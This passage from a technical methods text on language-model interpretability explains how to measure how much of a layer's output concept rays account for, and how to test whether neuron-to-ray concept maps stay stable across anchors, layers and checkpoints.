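Σ ‖m̂(t)‖² / Σ ‖m(t)‖²

Here m̂(t) is the best non-negative fit to m(t) using all the rays at once, which avoids double counting. Both sums run over the tokens in the sample.

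Contrast coverage measures how well a ray fits its concept on new texts. The researcher takes texts that played no part in computing the ray and subtracts the mean activation of those without the concept from the mean of those with it. If the result is δ, the coverage is

(δ·r_k)² / ‖δ‖²

or zero if δ points away from the ray. This is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so a cosine of 0.5 means a coverage of only 25%. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use the same measure for several directions at once, ‖Uᵀδ‖² / ‖δ‖², where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1.

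The table of four neurons shows why neuron coverage is not enough. With a share threshold of 0.6 and no energy floor, neurons 1 and 4 each get a ray, so the map covers half the neurons. But these two have only 13.9% of the energy (5.02 of 36.02 units). An energy floor would remove neuron 4, halving neuron coverage but barely changing energy coverage.

The two versions of energy coverage can also differ widely, because a neuron's shares leave out whatever it writes outside the rays. For example, the neuron whose write vector had cosines of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 with *law*, *medicine* and *anger* received a clear *law* label. But if the rays are perpendicular, only 10% of what it writes lies along them. A layer full of such neurons would have complete neuron coverage, even though 90% of what each neuron writes would remain unexplained.

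### Anchors and ordinary text

Measuring a ray on its own anchors overstates its coverage. The ray is the difference between the anchor mean and the contrast mean, scaled to length 1, so it covers 100% of that difference by construction. Fitting several directions has a similar effect. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted twenty directions to a set of sentiment sentences, the directions covered 97.4 to 99.7% of the contrast in that set, averaged over the layers of each of five models. On held-out review domains, coverage was as low as 42.7%, in OLMo 3 7B.

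Energy coverage can also be measured on ordinary text, where it shows how much of the layer's usual output the chosen concepts account for. Anchor texts contain far more *law* and *medicine* than ordinary text, which also includes recipes, computer code and sports reports, and they leave many neurons inactive. A map of three concepts should therefore have low energy coverage on ordinary text, and this isn't a fault. It is more worrying if the rays capture a lot of energy on ordinary text but little of the held-out contrasts, because they then probably represent something common that isn't the concept.

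Coverage also depends on how it is averaged across tokens. Suppose one token has an energy of 1,000, half of it along the rays, and nine other tokens have an energy of 10 each, with 5% along the rays. Dividing the total energy along the rays by the total energy gives a coverage of 46%, but averaging the ten percentages gives 9.5%.

### What random directions would capture

In a space of d dimensions, a vector's energies along d perpendicular directions add up to its total energy, so a random direction captures 1/d of the total on average. Together, k random perpendicular directions capture k/d. For 64 directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6%. Only positive projections count for a ray, and these occur half the time, so 64 random rays capture about 0.8%.

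These are averages over many random sets. The value for a single set may be well above or below them because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so it is better to draw about a hundred sets and report the spread. If the map's rays overlap, the researcher can randomly rotate them all together, which preserves the angles between them.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same mathematics problems in eleven languages and measured how much of the change in activation between two translations of a problem lay within a fitted "language subspace". In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, 100 fitted directions captured 74.0% of the change on held-out problems. A random set of 100 directions captured 2.8%, the share expected from k/d (100/3,584).

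Capturing more than random directions is easy, so high capture alone is weak evidence that a subspace is specific to language. Punglia and colleagues also tested the directions in which the activations vary most, which are found without language labels. On a second set of problems, they compared sets of ten directions at the layer where the language subspace captured least. The unlabelled directions captured 26.5% in one model and 34.6% in another, while a subspace built from the average activation for each language captured slightly less, 24.0% and 32.8%. A language subspace built from differences between translations of the same problem captured more than the unlabelled directions in all four models.

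These unlabelled directions (the principal components) also give an upper limit for a neuron-to-ray map, because no set of 64 directions can capture more of a sample's total energy than its own 64 leading components. If random rays capture 0.8%, the map 6% and the components 60%, the map is far above chance but captures only a tenth of what 64 directions could. That is acceptable if the aim is to find *law* neurons, but poor if the map is meant to summarise the whole layer.

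### Energy from the average activation

A ray can capture a large part of the energy on every token without distinguishing one token from another. Zhang and colleagues found an example in BAGEL, a model that interprets and generates images. They computed a direction that separates text from the states used to generate images, then measured the average fraction of a hidden state's energy along it. In six late layers, that fraction was 47 to 58%.

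Most of that share came from the average hidden state. The cosine between the direction and the average had an absolute value between 0.71 and 0.79. If every hidden state were equal to the average, the direction would hold the square of that cosine, or 50 to 62%, and the measured shares are only slightly lower. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average first, the share dropped to between 0.43 and 3.16%. This is still 15 to 118 times the share for a random direction, so the direction captures real differences between states, but those differences account for a small part of the original share.

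The same thing could easily happen in a neuron-to-ray map. Suppose a researcher computes an *English* ray by contrasting English with Spanish texts, then measures coverage on English news. Nearly every token will extend along the ray, so the ray will seem to explain a large part of the layer. Centring removes this constant part but also shrinks the total energy in the denominator, so coverage sometimes goes up. In one layer of Chameleon-7B, the energy along a similar direction rose from 0.10% to 0.38% after centring.

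Like the J-lens experiments, Chameleon shows that a direction with very little energy can matter. At layer 5, the direction held 0.14% of the centred energy, about five times as much as a random direction. Removing it lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on a logic task by 5.6. At layer 20, it held less than half as much energy as a random direction, and removing it hardly changed the navigation score. Two layers are limited evidence, but here the comparison with a random direction is a better guide to the effect of removal than the percentage itself.

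### Concepts in low-variance directions

The mismatch between energy and meaning might also be more systematic. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) studied 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as male and female or a country and its capital. For each of 17 models, they computed concept directions from differences in mean activation at the final layer and compared them with the principal directions of the unembedding table.

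These principal directions can be ranked by how much the table varies along them. On average, capturing half of a concept direction's energy took the top-ranked directions that together hold 92.6% of the table's variance, compared with 75.8% for a random direction. The concepts therefore lay mostly in directions where the table varies little.

Subtracting one mean from another could produce this pattern by itself, because the two words in a pair share large components that cancel. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoder features in three models and linear probes in two. Neither method subtracts paired activations, and both gave the same pattern.

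The effect doesn't appear in every model. Two small Llama models showed almost no difference between concept and random directions, and OLMoE showed the reverse (62.0% for concepts, 73.6% for random directions). The paper counts all 17 models as examples because a second measure is negative in each of them. But that measure is also negative for random directions in the nine Qwen models where the paper reports the comparison, so a negative score alone is not convincing.

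The high-variance directions seem to be occupied partly by grammar. Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from either the top or the bottom tenth of the principal directions. In six of eight models, the top tenth gave better accuracy, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In the other two, both Qwen 2.5 models, the bottom tenth was better. In every model, both tenths gave much worse accuracy than the full vector.

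The variance in this study is that of the unembedding, not the activations, so the results don't measure how much energy a concept has on a token. They also cover only simple, word-level concepts. But they are a reason not to choose concepts by how much they raise coverage. If high variance in the activations is also mostly grammatical, a researcher who keeps adding the rays with the most energy could end up with a map of punctuation and word endings.

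In the four models the paper tested, differences between rows of the unembedding showed the opposite pattern, with more energy in the high-variance directions than differences between random pairs of tokens have. Vocabulary anchors like SemRF's may therefore have quite different coverage from text anchors for the same concepts.

### How much of a concept fits on one ray

Contrast coverage tests the decision to give each concept a single ray. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared single directions with sets of twenty directions on held-out groups of texts: review domains for sentiment, topics for political stance and symptoms for depression. The sets of twenty covered more of the held-out contrast in all 440 comparisons.

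Using more directions always increases coverage somewhat, but chance would add only about 1% in these models. The researchers also looked for a better single direction. They chose among twelve candidates, including Fisher directions and logistic probes, by validation on the other groups, but the chosen direction did worse than the simple difference of means in 28 of 60 conditions. For sentiment and political leaning, directions fitted to texts that express the concept covered more than the same number fitted to neutral texts on the same topics, so the extra directions did not merely represent the topic.

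How much one direction covers depends heavily on the contrast texts. In another experiment, the researchers compared the difference of means with a conceptor that retains ten directions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages of the held-out contrast:

| Concept | Contrast texts | One direction | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Flourishing | 23.1 | 66.9 |
| Depression | Ordinary functioning | 34.6 | 68.3 |
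| Depression | Explicit absence of the symptom | 80.3 | 84.0 |
| Positive sentiment | Negative sentiment | 24.4 | 26.0 |
| Positive sentiment | Neutral description | 52.6 | 62.8 |
| Positive sentiment | Neutral attitude | 87.7 | 88.7 |
| Left-leaning policy | Right-leaning policy | 14.4 | 28.1 |
| Left-leaning policy | Neutral description | 62.3 | 76.9 |
| Left-leaning policy | Undecided | 58.2 | 73.6 |

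(The figures for ten directions also reflect some shrinkage by the conceptor, so they slightly understate pure coverage.)

A single direction did worst when the contrast was an opposite. This was true in all five models for political leaning, but there were exceptions for sentiment and depression. It is another reason not to use opposites in a map with one ray per concept. The high figures are also somewhat suspect, because texts that deny a symptom may all use similar words for denying it, and a ray that represents those words would carry over well from one symptom to the next without representing depression. Using more directions doesn't guarantee a better result. In OLMo 3 7B, ten directions covered only 3.7% of the contrast between positive and negative sentiment, compared with 19.0% for the single direction, although the difference was within the margin of error.

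Recognising a concept is an easier task. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two sides of a concept apart in held-out sentences. In 25 of 30 conditions, features from a single direction did better than features from twenty. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) similarly reports that one direction in the later layers separated literal from figurative uses of nouns with an AUC of about 0.9, and that adding directions made the separation worse.

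A single ray may be enough to detect a concept, but it can miss some of the neurons that write it. If the *depression* ray covers 23% of the difference between depressed and flourishing texts, neurons that write the other 77% get little or no credit along the ray. Many of them will end up under "none" in the map, even though they contribute to the concept.

#### Concepts as regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give a possible reason for the missing part. They describe a model's activations as a collection of regions, using a method called a mixture of factor analysers. Each region has a centre μ_k and ten local directions, the columns of a matrix W_k. An activation h that belongs to region k is approximately

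h ≈ μ_k + W_k z

where the ten numbers in z give its position relative to the centre. They fitted up to 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from each layer they studied in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad, such as one for film and television genres.

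A broad concept often spanned several regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate but nearby regions. Shafran and colleagues had a language model judge, for 670 regions, whether the three nearest neighbours shared the region's theme. At least one neighbour did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%.

Suppose *emotion* consists of three regions whose centres, relative to unemotional text, lie at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the anchors represent all three equally, the difference of means points along (1, 1, 1), and the ray is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). This single ray covers 33% of the contrast for each region, and with n such regions it would cover 1/n. It still responds to every kind of emotion, so it can work well as a detector, but a neuron that writes only *happiness*, one of the three regions, has two thirds of its energy outside the ray.

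A ray also differs from a region in that any vector extending far enough in the right direction scores highly on the ray, while only nearby vectors belong to the region. A token with a very large activation could therefore score highly on *emotion* while being far from all three regions.

Splitting the concept into narrower ones helps with the first problem. Separate rays for *happiness*, *surprise* and *fear* would cover all of this example, but the list would be longer and the rays would overlap more. Some information lies in the position within a region, and splitting won't help with that. Shafran and colleagues tested whether they could change particular variables in Gemma-2-2B by editing its activations. When they used only the centres of the regions, they did as well as before on the country, continent and language of a place, but the score for the position of the correct answer in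 a multiple-choice question fell from 80% to 39%. If a variable like this uses a different local direction in each region, averaging over many texts could cancel most of it, and no single ray would represent it well.

Their paper also reports a score similar to coverage: the summed lengths of the parts of an activation that annotators could interpret, divided by the summed lengths of all its parts. The score was 0.96 for regions and 0.29 for sparse autoencoders. This gap should not be read as a difference in energy coverage, because the region method splits an activation into only two parts, and the larger one, the centre, probably contains the average activation that all tokens share. If annotators can interpret the centre, the score counts that shared average as interpreted too.

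### Covering a concept without containing it

Even high contrast coverage doesn't mean that the ray holds everything the model stores about the concept. Punglia and colleagues removed their language subspaces completely from the activations and trained new classifiers on what was left. These classifiers still identified the correct language out of eleven more than 99.7% of the time. But when ten directions were removed, the accuracy of classifiers trained before the removal fell to between 24 and 36% at the layers with the lowest capture in three of the four models. Those classifiers had learned to rely on the removed directions, although the information was still available elsewhere.

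Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, use two measures to test whether a subspace contains a concept. Retention is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the part of the activation inside the subspace, and leakage is the accuracy of one trained on the part outside. The subspace contains the concept if retention is as high as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the full activation and leakage is no higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

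Subspaces for gender and profession in BERT can be found from the weights of a logistic classifier or with LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts. In one comparison, both kinds of subspace had the highest possible retention, but the logistic subspaces left a lot of information about the concept outside (high leakage), while the LEACE subspaces left almost none. Since different subspaces can retain a concept equally well, it is risky to call any one "the" location of the concept. In a neuron-to-ray map, high leakage means that neurons with no credit on the ray may also carry the concept.

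Naowarat and colleagues use separate data to find the subspace, train the classifiers and test them. This separation matters particularly for leakage because LEACE guarantees zero leakage when the same data are used to fit the subspace and train the classifier, but in a speech model there was still leakage on new data.

### What to put in a coverage report

A coverage report has to give the conditions as well as the percentages. The layer belongs among them: in the four models of Punglia and colleagues, capture was lowest between 51 and 67% of the way through and rose again towards the output. Here is an invented report for a map with 64 rays in a layer with 4,096 dimensions:

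| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Text | 2 million tokens of web text, without the first token of each document |
| Activations | Output of the MLP in layer 16, centred on the average over the same text |
| Assignment rule | Largest share at least 0.6; floor at 5% of the mean energy per neuron |
| Neurons | 21% with one ray, 8% shared, 11% unselective, 60% too weak |
| Energy those neurons write | 34% with one ray, 12% shared, 53% unselective, 1% too weak |
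| Output energy along the rays | 6% of the total (31% without centring) |
| The same for other directions | 0.8% for random rays, 60% for 64 principal components |
| The same on held-out anchors | 17% |
| Held-out contrasts | Median 44%; lowest 9%, for *anger* |
| Classifier accuracy for *law* | 93% from the ray, 97% after removing the ray |

The 31% without centring would have been misleading as the main result, since most of it comes from the average output. The *anger* ray needs new anchors or a split into narrower concepts before anyone uses its list of neurons. The *law* ray is a good detector, but given the 97% result, the rest of the vector also carries the concept, so neurons not listed under *law* are probably also involved.

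## Testing whether the map is stable

If another researcher wrote new anchors for the same concepts, the new map should look much like the old one. Changes in the directions of the rays and changes in the neurons assigned to them are worth measuring separately, because either can occur without the other.

### Comparing rays and comparing assignments

The usual measure of agreement between two estimates of a ray is their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses the spread expected by chance, 1/√d in d dimensions, as its baseline. In 4,096 dimensions that is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.2 is very unlikely to arise by chance. But two rays with that cosine are 78° apart, so beating chance does not by itself show that the estimates agree closely.

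To test whether the assignments are stable, the researcher can compare the two lists of neurons for a concept using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 neurons with 70 in common have an index of 70/130, or 0.54. Two random lists of 100 from one layer of GPT-2 would share about three neurons.

Whole maps are harder to compare. Most neurons may have no ray in either map, which makes the agreement look high. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

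κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the fraction of neurons with the same label in both maps, and p_e is the fraction expected by chance, given how common each label is. Suppose both maps assign no ray to 80% of neurons, *law* to 10% and *medicine* to 10%. They would then agree on 66% of neurons by chance (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If they agree on 83%, kappa is 0.17/0.34, or 0.5.

A neuron's label can change even when the label's ray barely moves. In an invented plane where *medicine* and *law* are at right angles, a neuron's write vector lies 44° from *law* and 46° from *medicine*, so its shares are 0.52 for *law* and 0.48 for *medicine*. New anchors then turn the *law* ray 3° away from the neuron. The old and new *law* rays have a cosine of 0.999, but the neuron's shares are now 0.49 for *law* and 0.51 for *medicine*, so a hard assignment moves it to *medicine*. A fairer test compares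 the shares, using half the sum of their absolute changes. This is the fraction of the neuron's energy that moved between rays, only about 3% here.

### How many anchors a ray needs

A simple model of noise shows how agreement between rays depends on the number of texts. Suppose each text's vector is the true mean of its set plus noise that is independent across texts and coordinates, with variance s² in each of the d coordinates. Averaging n texts divides the variance by n, and subtracting an equally noisy contrast mean doubles it. The noise in the difference of means has an expected squared length of 2ds²/n.

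If the true difference has squared length D, each estimate has an expected squared length of D + 2ds²/n. The noise in two independent estimates cancels on average in their dot product, which leaves D. Dividing one by the other gives

expected cosine ≈ D / (D + 2ds²/n)

For d = 4,096, s² = 1 and D = 64, the results are:

| Texts per side | Squared length of the noise | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
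| 32 | 256 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 64 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 2,432 | 3.4 | 0.95 |

It takes so many texts because the true difference has length 8, while the noise in a single text has length 64. Each estimate is closer to the true direction than to another estimate. Its cosine with the true direction is the square root of the figure in the table, which is 0.45 for 32 texts and 0.89 for 512.

Real activations break these assumptions. Their variance differs greatly between directions. One can replace 2ds² with the total variance of both sets, but if a few directions account for most of that variance, the cosine will vary widely from one pair of estimates to the next. Texts on the same topic are also not independent, so 500 stories on ten topics carry less information than 500 unrelated ones. Matched pairs, however, reduce the noise.

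A curve of the same form, 1/(1 + c/n), nevertheless fits some real data in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026). Here c is the number of pairs at which two estimates reach a cosine of 0.5. It is 128 in the invented example, but it was 3.3 for GPT-2, and the median over concepts was about 49 for Google's Gemma-2-2B. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 requires 19 times c, or about 63 pairs for GPT-2 and 930 for Gemma. The Gemma figure is an extrapolation, and c was about 81 in a separate pilot. Some concepts, such as deception and authorization, would need well over 1,200 pairs.

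Henry attributes the difference to how widely the contrast varies from pair to pair. In Gemma-2-2B this variation spreads over the equivalent of 20 to 78 directions, compared with 3 to 14 in other models. Henry also split the 250 pairs for each concept in half and compared the rays from the two halves. Seven other models averaged between 0.966 and 0.975, but Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.760, close to the 0.72 that the curve predicts for 125 pairs. Classifiers trained on half of Gemma-2-2B's pairs still recognised the other half with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.999, so the low average does not mean that the model lacks the concepts.

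*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests that about 150 pairs are enough for most of its 36 datasets. For most of them, the cosine with a vector computed from 500 pairs reached 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. But the smaller sets appear to come from those same 500 pairs, so the two vectors share some of their noise, which raises the cosine. Under the simple model, a cosine of 0.9 between the vectors from 100 pairs and from the full 500 corresponds to only about 0.76 between vectors from two separate sets of 100.

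### How noisy rays affect the assignments

Noise in a ray affects the assignments less than these cosines suggest. If the noise spreads evenly over thousands of dimensions, very little of it lies along any one write vector. If a neuron's write vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the true *law* ray in the example above, its cosine with the estimated ray would be about 0.27, give or take 0.007, with 512 texts per side. With 32 texts it would be about 0.13, give or take 0.014, which is still clearly above zero. A neuron with a true cosine of 0.02 would be indistinguishable from noise. Changing the anchors should therefore change the bottom of a list but not the top.

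A more serious problem arises when some rays are noisier than others. Suppose *anger* has 32 texts per side and *law* has 512, and a neuron has true cosines of 0.3 with *anger* and 0.2 with *law*. About 69% of its energy along the two rays belongs to *anger*. But the estimated cosines would be about 0.13 and 0.18, which would assign 64% of that energy to *law*. New anchor sets of the same sizes would produce the same error, so it can appear in both maps when two are compared.

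More anchors for *anger* would solve this. Another correction takes less work: divide each cosine by the square root of its ray's expected agreement with an independent estimate. That agreement is 0.2 for *anger* and 0.8 for *law* here, so the division restores the cosines to 0.3 for *anger* and 0.2 for *law*. In a real model, the noise is strongest in the directions where texts vary most, so neurons that write along those directions will be less stable than this calculation implies.

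### Eight tests in order

It makes sense to start with the tests that change least:

| Test | What changes | What low agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half | Which half of the anchors is in use | Too few anchors, or anchors that express different things |
| Bootstrap | Which anchors appear, and how often | A few anchors dominate the ray, or a neuron is nearly tied |
| Paraphrase | The wording, but not the content | The ray depends on particular words or sentence patterns |
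| Second author | All the anchors, but not the definition | The first author's style or topics, or a vague definition |
| Token position | Which tokens enter the average | The ray partly represents the token's role in the text |
| Estimator | The formula for the direction | Uneven scatter, or a classifier that has not finished training |
| Neighbouring layer | The layer | The model is still changing how it represents the concept |
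| Another checkpoint | The model's weights | Training has moved the concept, or the neurons that write it |

After each change, the researcher recomputes both the rays and the assignments. Before making any changes, it is useful to run the same procedure twice. When Henry remeasured one small model's score on a test of layer choice with the same number of pairs, it fell from 59% to 29%. The new run had overwritten the old data, so Henry could not find the cause.

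Every later test also includes the sampling noise that the split-half test measures. If two authors' rays have a cosine of 0.6, the authors may have written different kinds of anchors, or both may have written too few. When the two sets contain separate texts, the researcher can correct for the noise:

corrected cosine = cos(r_A, r_B) / √(c_A c_B)

Here c_A is the expected cosine between two independent rays from sets as large as author A's, and c_B is the same for author B. Rays from half-sized sets agree less closely than rays from full-sized ones. Under the simple model, a cosine of c between halves implies a cosine of 2c/(1 + c) between full sets, so 0.8 for halves becomes 0.89 for full sets. If both authors have 0.89, the corrected cosine is 0.67, which suggests a real difference between their anchors. If c_A and c_B were both 0.6, the corrected cosine would be 1, and noise alone would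 explain the gap.

### Halves and resamples

Most of the vectors in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* pass the split-half test, with cosines of at least 0.91. The exceptions are the image vectors for emotions and spatial relations in two of the three models, whose cosines range from 0.45 to 0.84. Testing one or two concepts and assuming the rest are equally stable is therefore risky.

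Two rays can also give nearly the same readings while pointing in different directions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits one direction to the shared preferences of 941 people. When it was fitted to each half of these people separately, the two directions had a cosine of only 0.372. But their scores on new comparisons had a correlation of 0.924, and the first half's direction predicted the second half's choices almost as well as the second half's own direction did (66.97% against 67.17%). This can happen when the data vary little in the directions where the two vectors differ. Either vector would work as a detector, but a neuron-to-ray map compares write vectors with the ray itself, so the two could give quite different lists of neurons.

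In a bootstrap, the researcher draws a new set of the same size from the existing anchors, allowing repeats, recomputes the ray, and does this hundreds of times. The cosines between the new rays and the original need a different baseline, because all the rays come from the same texts. Even if the anchors and contrasts did not differ, so that the original ray was pure noise, each new ray would have a cosine of about 0.71 with it. In the 32-text example above, that cosine would be about 0.75, although two rays from independent sets of that size have a cosine of only 0.2.

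The bootstrap is more useful for the assignments, since it shows how often each neuron keeps its label. A neuron assigned to *law* in 990 of 1,000 resamples has a label that is secure against sampling error, but one assigned to *law* in only 550 should have a shared entry.

*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) refitted its directions for chemical properties on 100 resamples. For nearly all of them, the median cosine with the original direction was close to 1. The paper warns that this stability does not rule out confounds. Similarly, an anchor set with a consistent flaw will give a ray that is stable but wrong. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers a model towards particular languages, resamples both the subspace and the prompts used to measure its effect. It scores the subspace's stability as 1 minus the average sine of the angles between the resampled and original subspaces. For a single ray,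 this score is stricter than the cosine. For example, an angle of 8° scores 0.86 instead of 0.99.

### New wording and new authors

For the paraphrase test, "The water in the lake was freezing" might become "The lake was icy cold". Both versions are about a lake, so they share much of their noise, and the two rays should agree better than split halves do. If they agree less well, the wording strongly affects the ray.

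Anchor texts by a second author also differ in topic and style. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports a similar test on a speech model, comparing emotion directions computed from five of ten speakers with directions from the other five. The anger direction had a cosine of 0.65 with its counterpart from the other speakers and 0.60 with surprise. For happiness, the values were 0.60 and 0.59. Sadness was much more distinct, with a cosine 0.58 higher with its counterpart than with the nearest other emotion.

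The margin over the nearest other concept matters as much as the cosine. A cosine of 0.65 between two authors' *law* rays may be good enough when no other ray comes above 0.1, but it would not be enough to separate *law* from a *business* ray at 0.60. The comparison also needs different authors. In the speech study, the same ten speakers contributed to every direction, and about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the shared voices.

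Henry's texts came from 14 language models made by five companies. In a companion study, the results held when any one of these models was left out. This suggests that the results don't depend on patterns in one model's writing, but language models may share such patterns, and Henry has not repeated the work with texts written by people.

### Token positions and estimators

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, compared directions across token positions, definitions and estimators. They trained a model of 3 million parameters on a version of Countdown, a puzzle about combining six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search, including dead ends and backtracking. The researchers computed directions at tokens such as operands, operators and results for two kinds of correctness: whether the target is still reachable without backtracking,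 and whether the final answer will be correct.

To measure agreement across K positions, they scaled the K directions to length 1 and took their mean, ū. The score is

(K‖ū‖² − 1) / (K − 1)

which equals the average cosine over all pairs of directions. It works equally well for a ray computed at several token positions. If five such rays have a mean of length 0.9, their average cosine is 0.76.

For final-answer correctness, the difference of means had the highest median agreement across positions in every type of component. For both this method and the probe, agreement was highest in the attention heads (the units of a layer's attention part). Agreement between successive positions was lower or more variable in the residual stream and the MLP outputs, which matter more for a neuron-to-ray map. Some of the agreement may also come from the task. Nwadike and colleagues point out that the model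 usually backtracks to a state from which the target is reachable, so there is little reason to expect the tokens around that step to differ.

The two definitions of correctness, reachability and final-answer correctness, gave noticeably different directions. Even in the attention heads, their difference-of-means directions had cosines of only around 0.5. Anyone who asks a second author for anchors should therefore supply a precise definition, or the test may compare two different concepts.

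Nwadike and colleagues' third estimator was a vector optimised directly to make correct final answers more likely. They measured how much of its squared length lay in the plane spanned by the probe and difference-of-means directions, a measure similar to contrast coverage. In the residual stream and MLP outputs, the result was close to that for a random vector. They argue that different methods need not recover the same vector in a high-dimensional space. This seems right because the three methods optimise different things. Disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, but the map should be labelled with the estimator used. Interventions are needed to find out which direction affects the model's behaviour, and in which contexts.

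Henry compared two estimators of a concept direction, the difference of means and the first principal component of the within-pair differences, for 17 concepts in six models. The two directions usually agreed closely, with a median cosine of 0.99, and the difference of means classified held-out texts slightly better, by less than 0.01 in AUC. They diverged where the variation in differences between pairs overwhelmed the average difference. The gap in AUC did not shrink as the number of training pairs rose from 10 to 200, so sampling noise was not the cause. Researchers can use the same check for any two estimators, since disagreement due to noise should shrink as they add anchors.

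Henry also compared the difference of means with a logistic probe. The average AUC was 0.965 for the difference of means and 0.998 for the probe, but most of the gap came from the 22 of 102 cases where the difference of means scored below 0.95. In those cases, the probe's AUC was 0.119 higher on average. The probe did as well as usual on authorization, causation and the severity of threats, so the information was present but the difference of means missed it. Both estimators did worse than usual on deception, and Henry suspects a problem with the texts or their labels.

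A fitted estimator can also give different directions when trained with different random seeds. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ten seeds gave directions with cosines between 0.68 and 0.97 after 1,500 training steps, as if the data supported several distinct solutions. After 10,000 steps, the average cosine between seeds was 0.9999.

### Rays that rotate from layer to layer

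Concept directions change substantially as a model processes a token. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, divides the model's layers into zones for each concept, using the separation between the two sets of texts at each layer:

S = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

Here tr Σ is a set's total variance. S often has several peaks across the model's depth, and each zone covers the layers around one peak, from one low point to the next. The sample-size formula uses c = 2/S², so a ray from a layer with poor separation needs more anchors.

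*Geometric Evolution Maps* then compares the difference of means at the first and last layers of each zone. Across 493 combinations of 17 concepts and 29 models, the cosine between the two averaged 0.285 and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cases. A neuron that writes exactly along the ray at the end of an average zone would have only about 8% of its energy along the ray at the start. A map that uses one ray for every layer could therefore miss many of the neurons that write the concept.

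Sampling noise explains little of this, because split halves at a single layer had a cosine of about 0.970 in seven of the models. Henry measured that cosine at the peak of a zone, and rays from the first layer are probably noisier. But even if split halves at the first layer had a cosine of only 0.5, correcting for noise would raise the average from 0.285 to about 0.35.

The exact average is less reliable than the general finding because narrow zones leave less room for rotation. The result therefore depends on where the method draws the boundaries. An earlier version of the paper gave 0.233 because it averaged the zones differently. The largest change between neighbouring layers depends much less on zone width and corresponds to an average cosine of 0.62. Henry also ignores the sign of each cosine, so a direction that reversed completely would count as unchanged. Rays are one-way, so a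 test of a neuron-to-ray map should keep the sign.

If the split-half cosine is high in two neighbouring layers but their rays agree poorly, each layer needs its own rays, and the anchors are not at fault. The relations between concepts may still be stable, because the angles between rays stay the same if all the rays rotate together. As Henry notes, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the geometry of their emotion vectors held across much of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing the angles between rays at each layer would show whether the same is true here.

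Letting an algorithm choose the layer also adds instability. When Henry used each half of the pairs separately to choose the layer just after a zone, the two halves gave the same layer in only 55.2% of 134 cases. The choice made little difference to the study's results, but the researcher should fix the layer before comparing assignments because each layer has different neurons.

### Another checkpoint

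A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, such as one made earlier in training or after fine-tuning. Both the rays and the write vectors may differ between two checkpoints. To find out which of them changed the map, the researcher can combine the old rays with the new write vectors. If this restores the old assignments, the rays have moved. If it doesn't, the write vectors have changed.

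The test only makes sense for checkpoints that descend from the same training run. Two models trained from different random starting points have unrelated coordinates and neuron numbers, so the cosine between their rays could be near zero even if both models represent the concept equally well. To compare such models, the researcher has to match neurons by the texts that activate them. This is possible for at least some neurons. Henry cites 2024 work by Gurnee and colleagues that found neurons in GPT-2 with consistent responses across five training runs.

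## How anchors bias the rays, and how to detect it

A ray can pass every stability test and still point in the wrong direction. If all the anchors share a flaw, so do both halves of the set and every resample. The resulting error is an anchor bias, and adding more anchors of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

Suppose the *law* anchors are sentences from contracts and judgments, while the contrast texts are chat messages. The anchors are then more legal than the contrasts, but also more formal. If the legal content shifts the mean activation by a vector of length T, and the formal style shifts it by a vector of length C at right angles to the first, the difference of means contains both. With T = C = 8, its cosine with the true *law* direction is

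T / √(T² + C²) = 8 / √(8² + 8²) ≈ 0.71

The noise model from the stability tests (4,096 dimensions, variance 1) shows what happens as the researcher adds texts:

| Texts per side | Cosine between two independent rays: no confound | The same with the confound | Cosine with the true direction: no confound | The same with the confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
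| 512 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 2,432 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

The confound adds the same component to the rays every time, which makes them more similar. High split-half stability is therefore not evidence against anchor bias. In the map, a neuron that writes only formal style has a cosine of 0.71 with the finished ray, the same as a neuron that writes only *law*, so the two would appear side by side on the *law* list.

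Differences in topic, length and punctuation can also bias a ray. *Anger* anchors may contain more exclamation marks than their contrasts. If the *medicine* anchors are longer than their contrasts, an average over tokens includes more late positions, so the ray partly represents position in the text.

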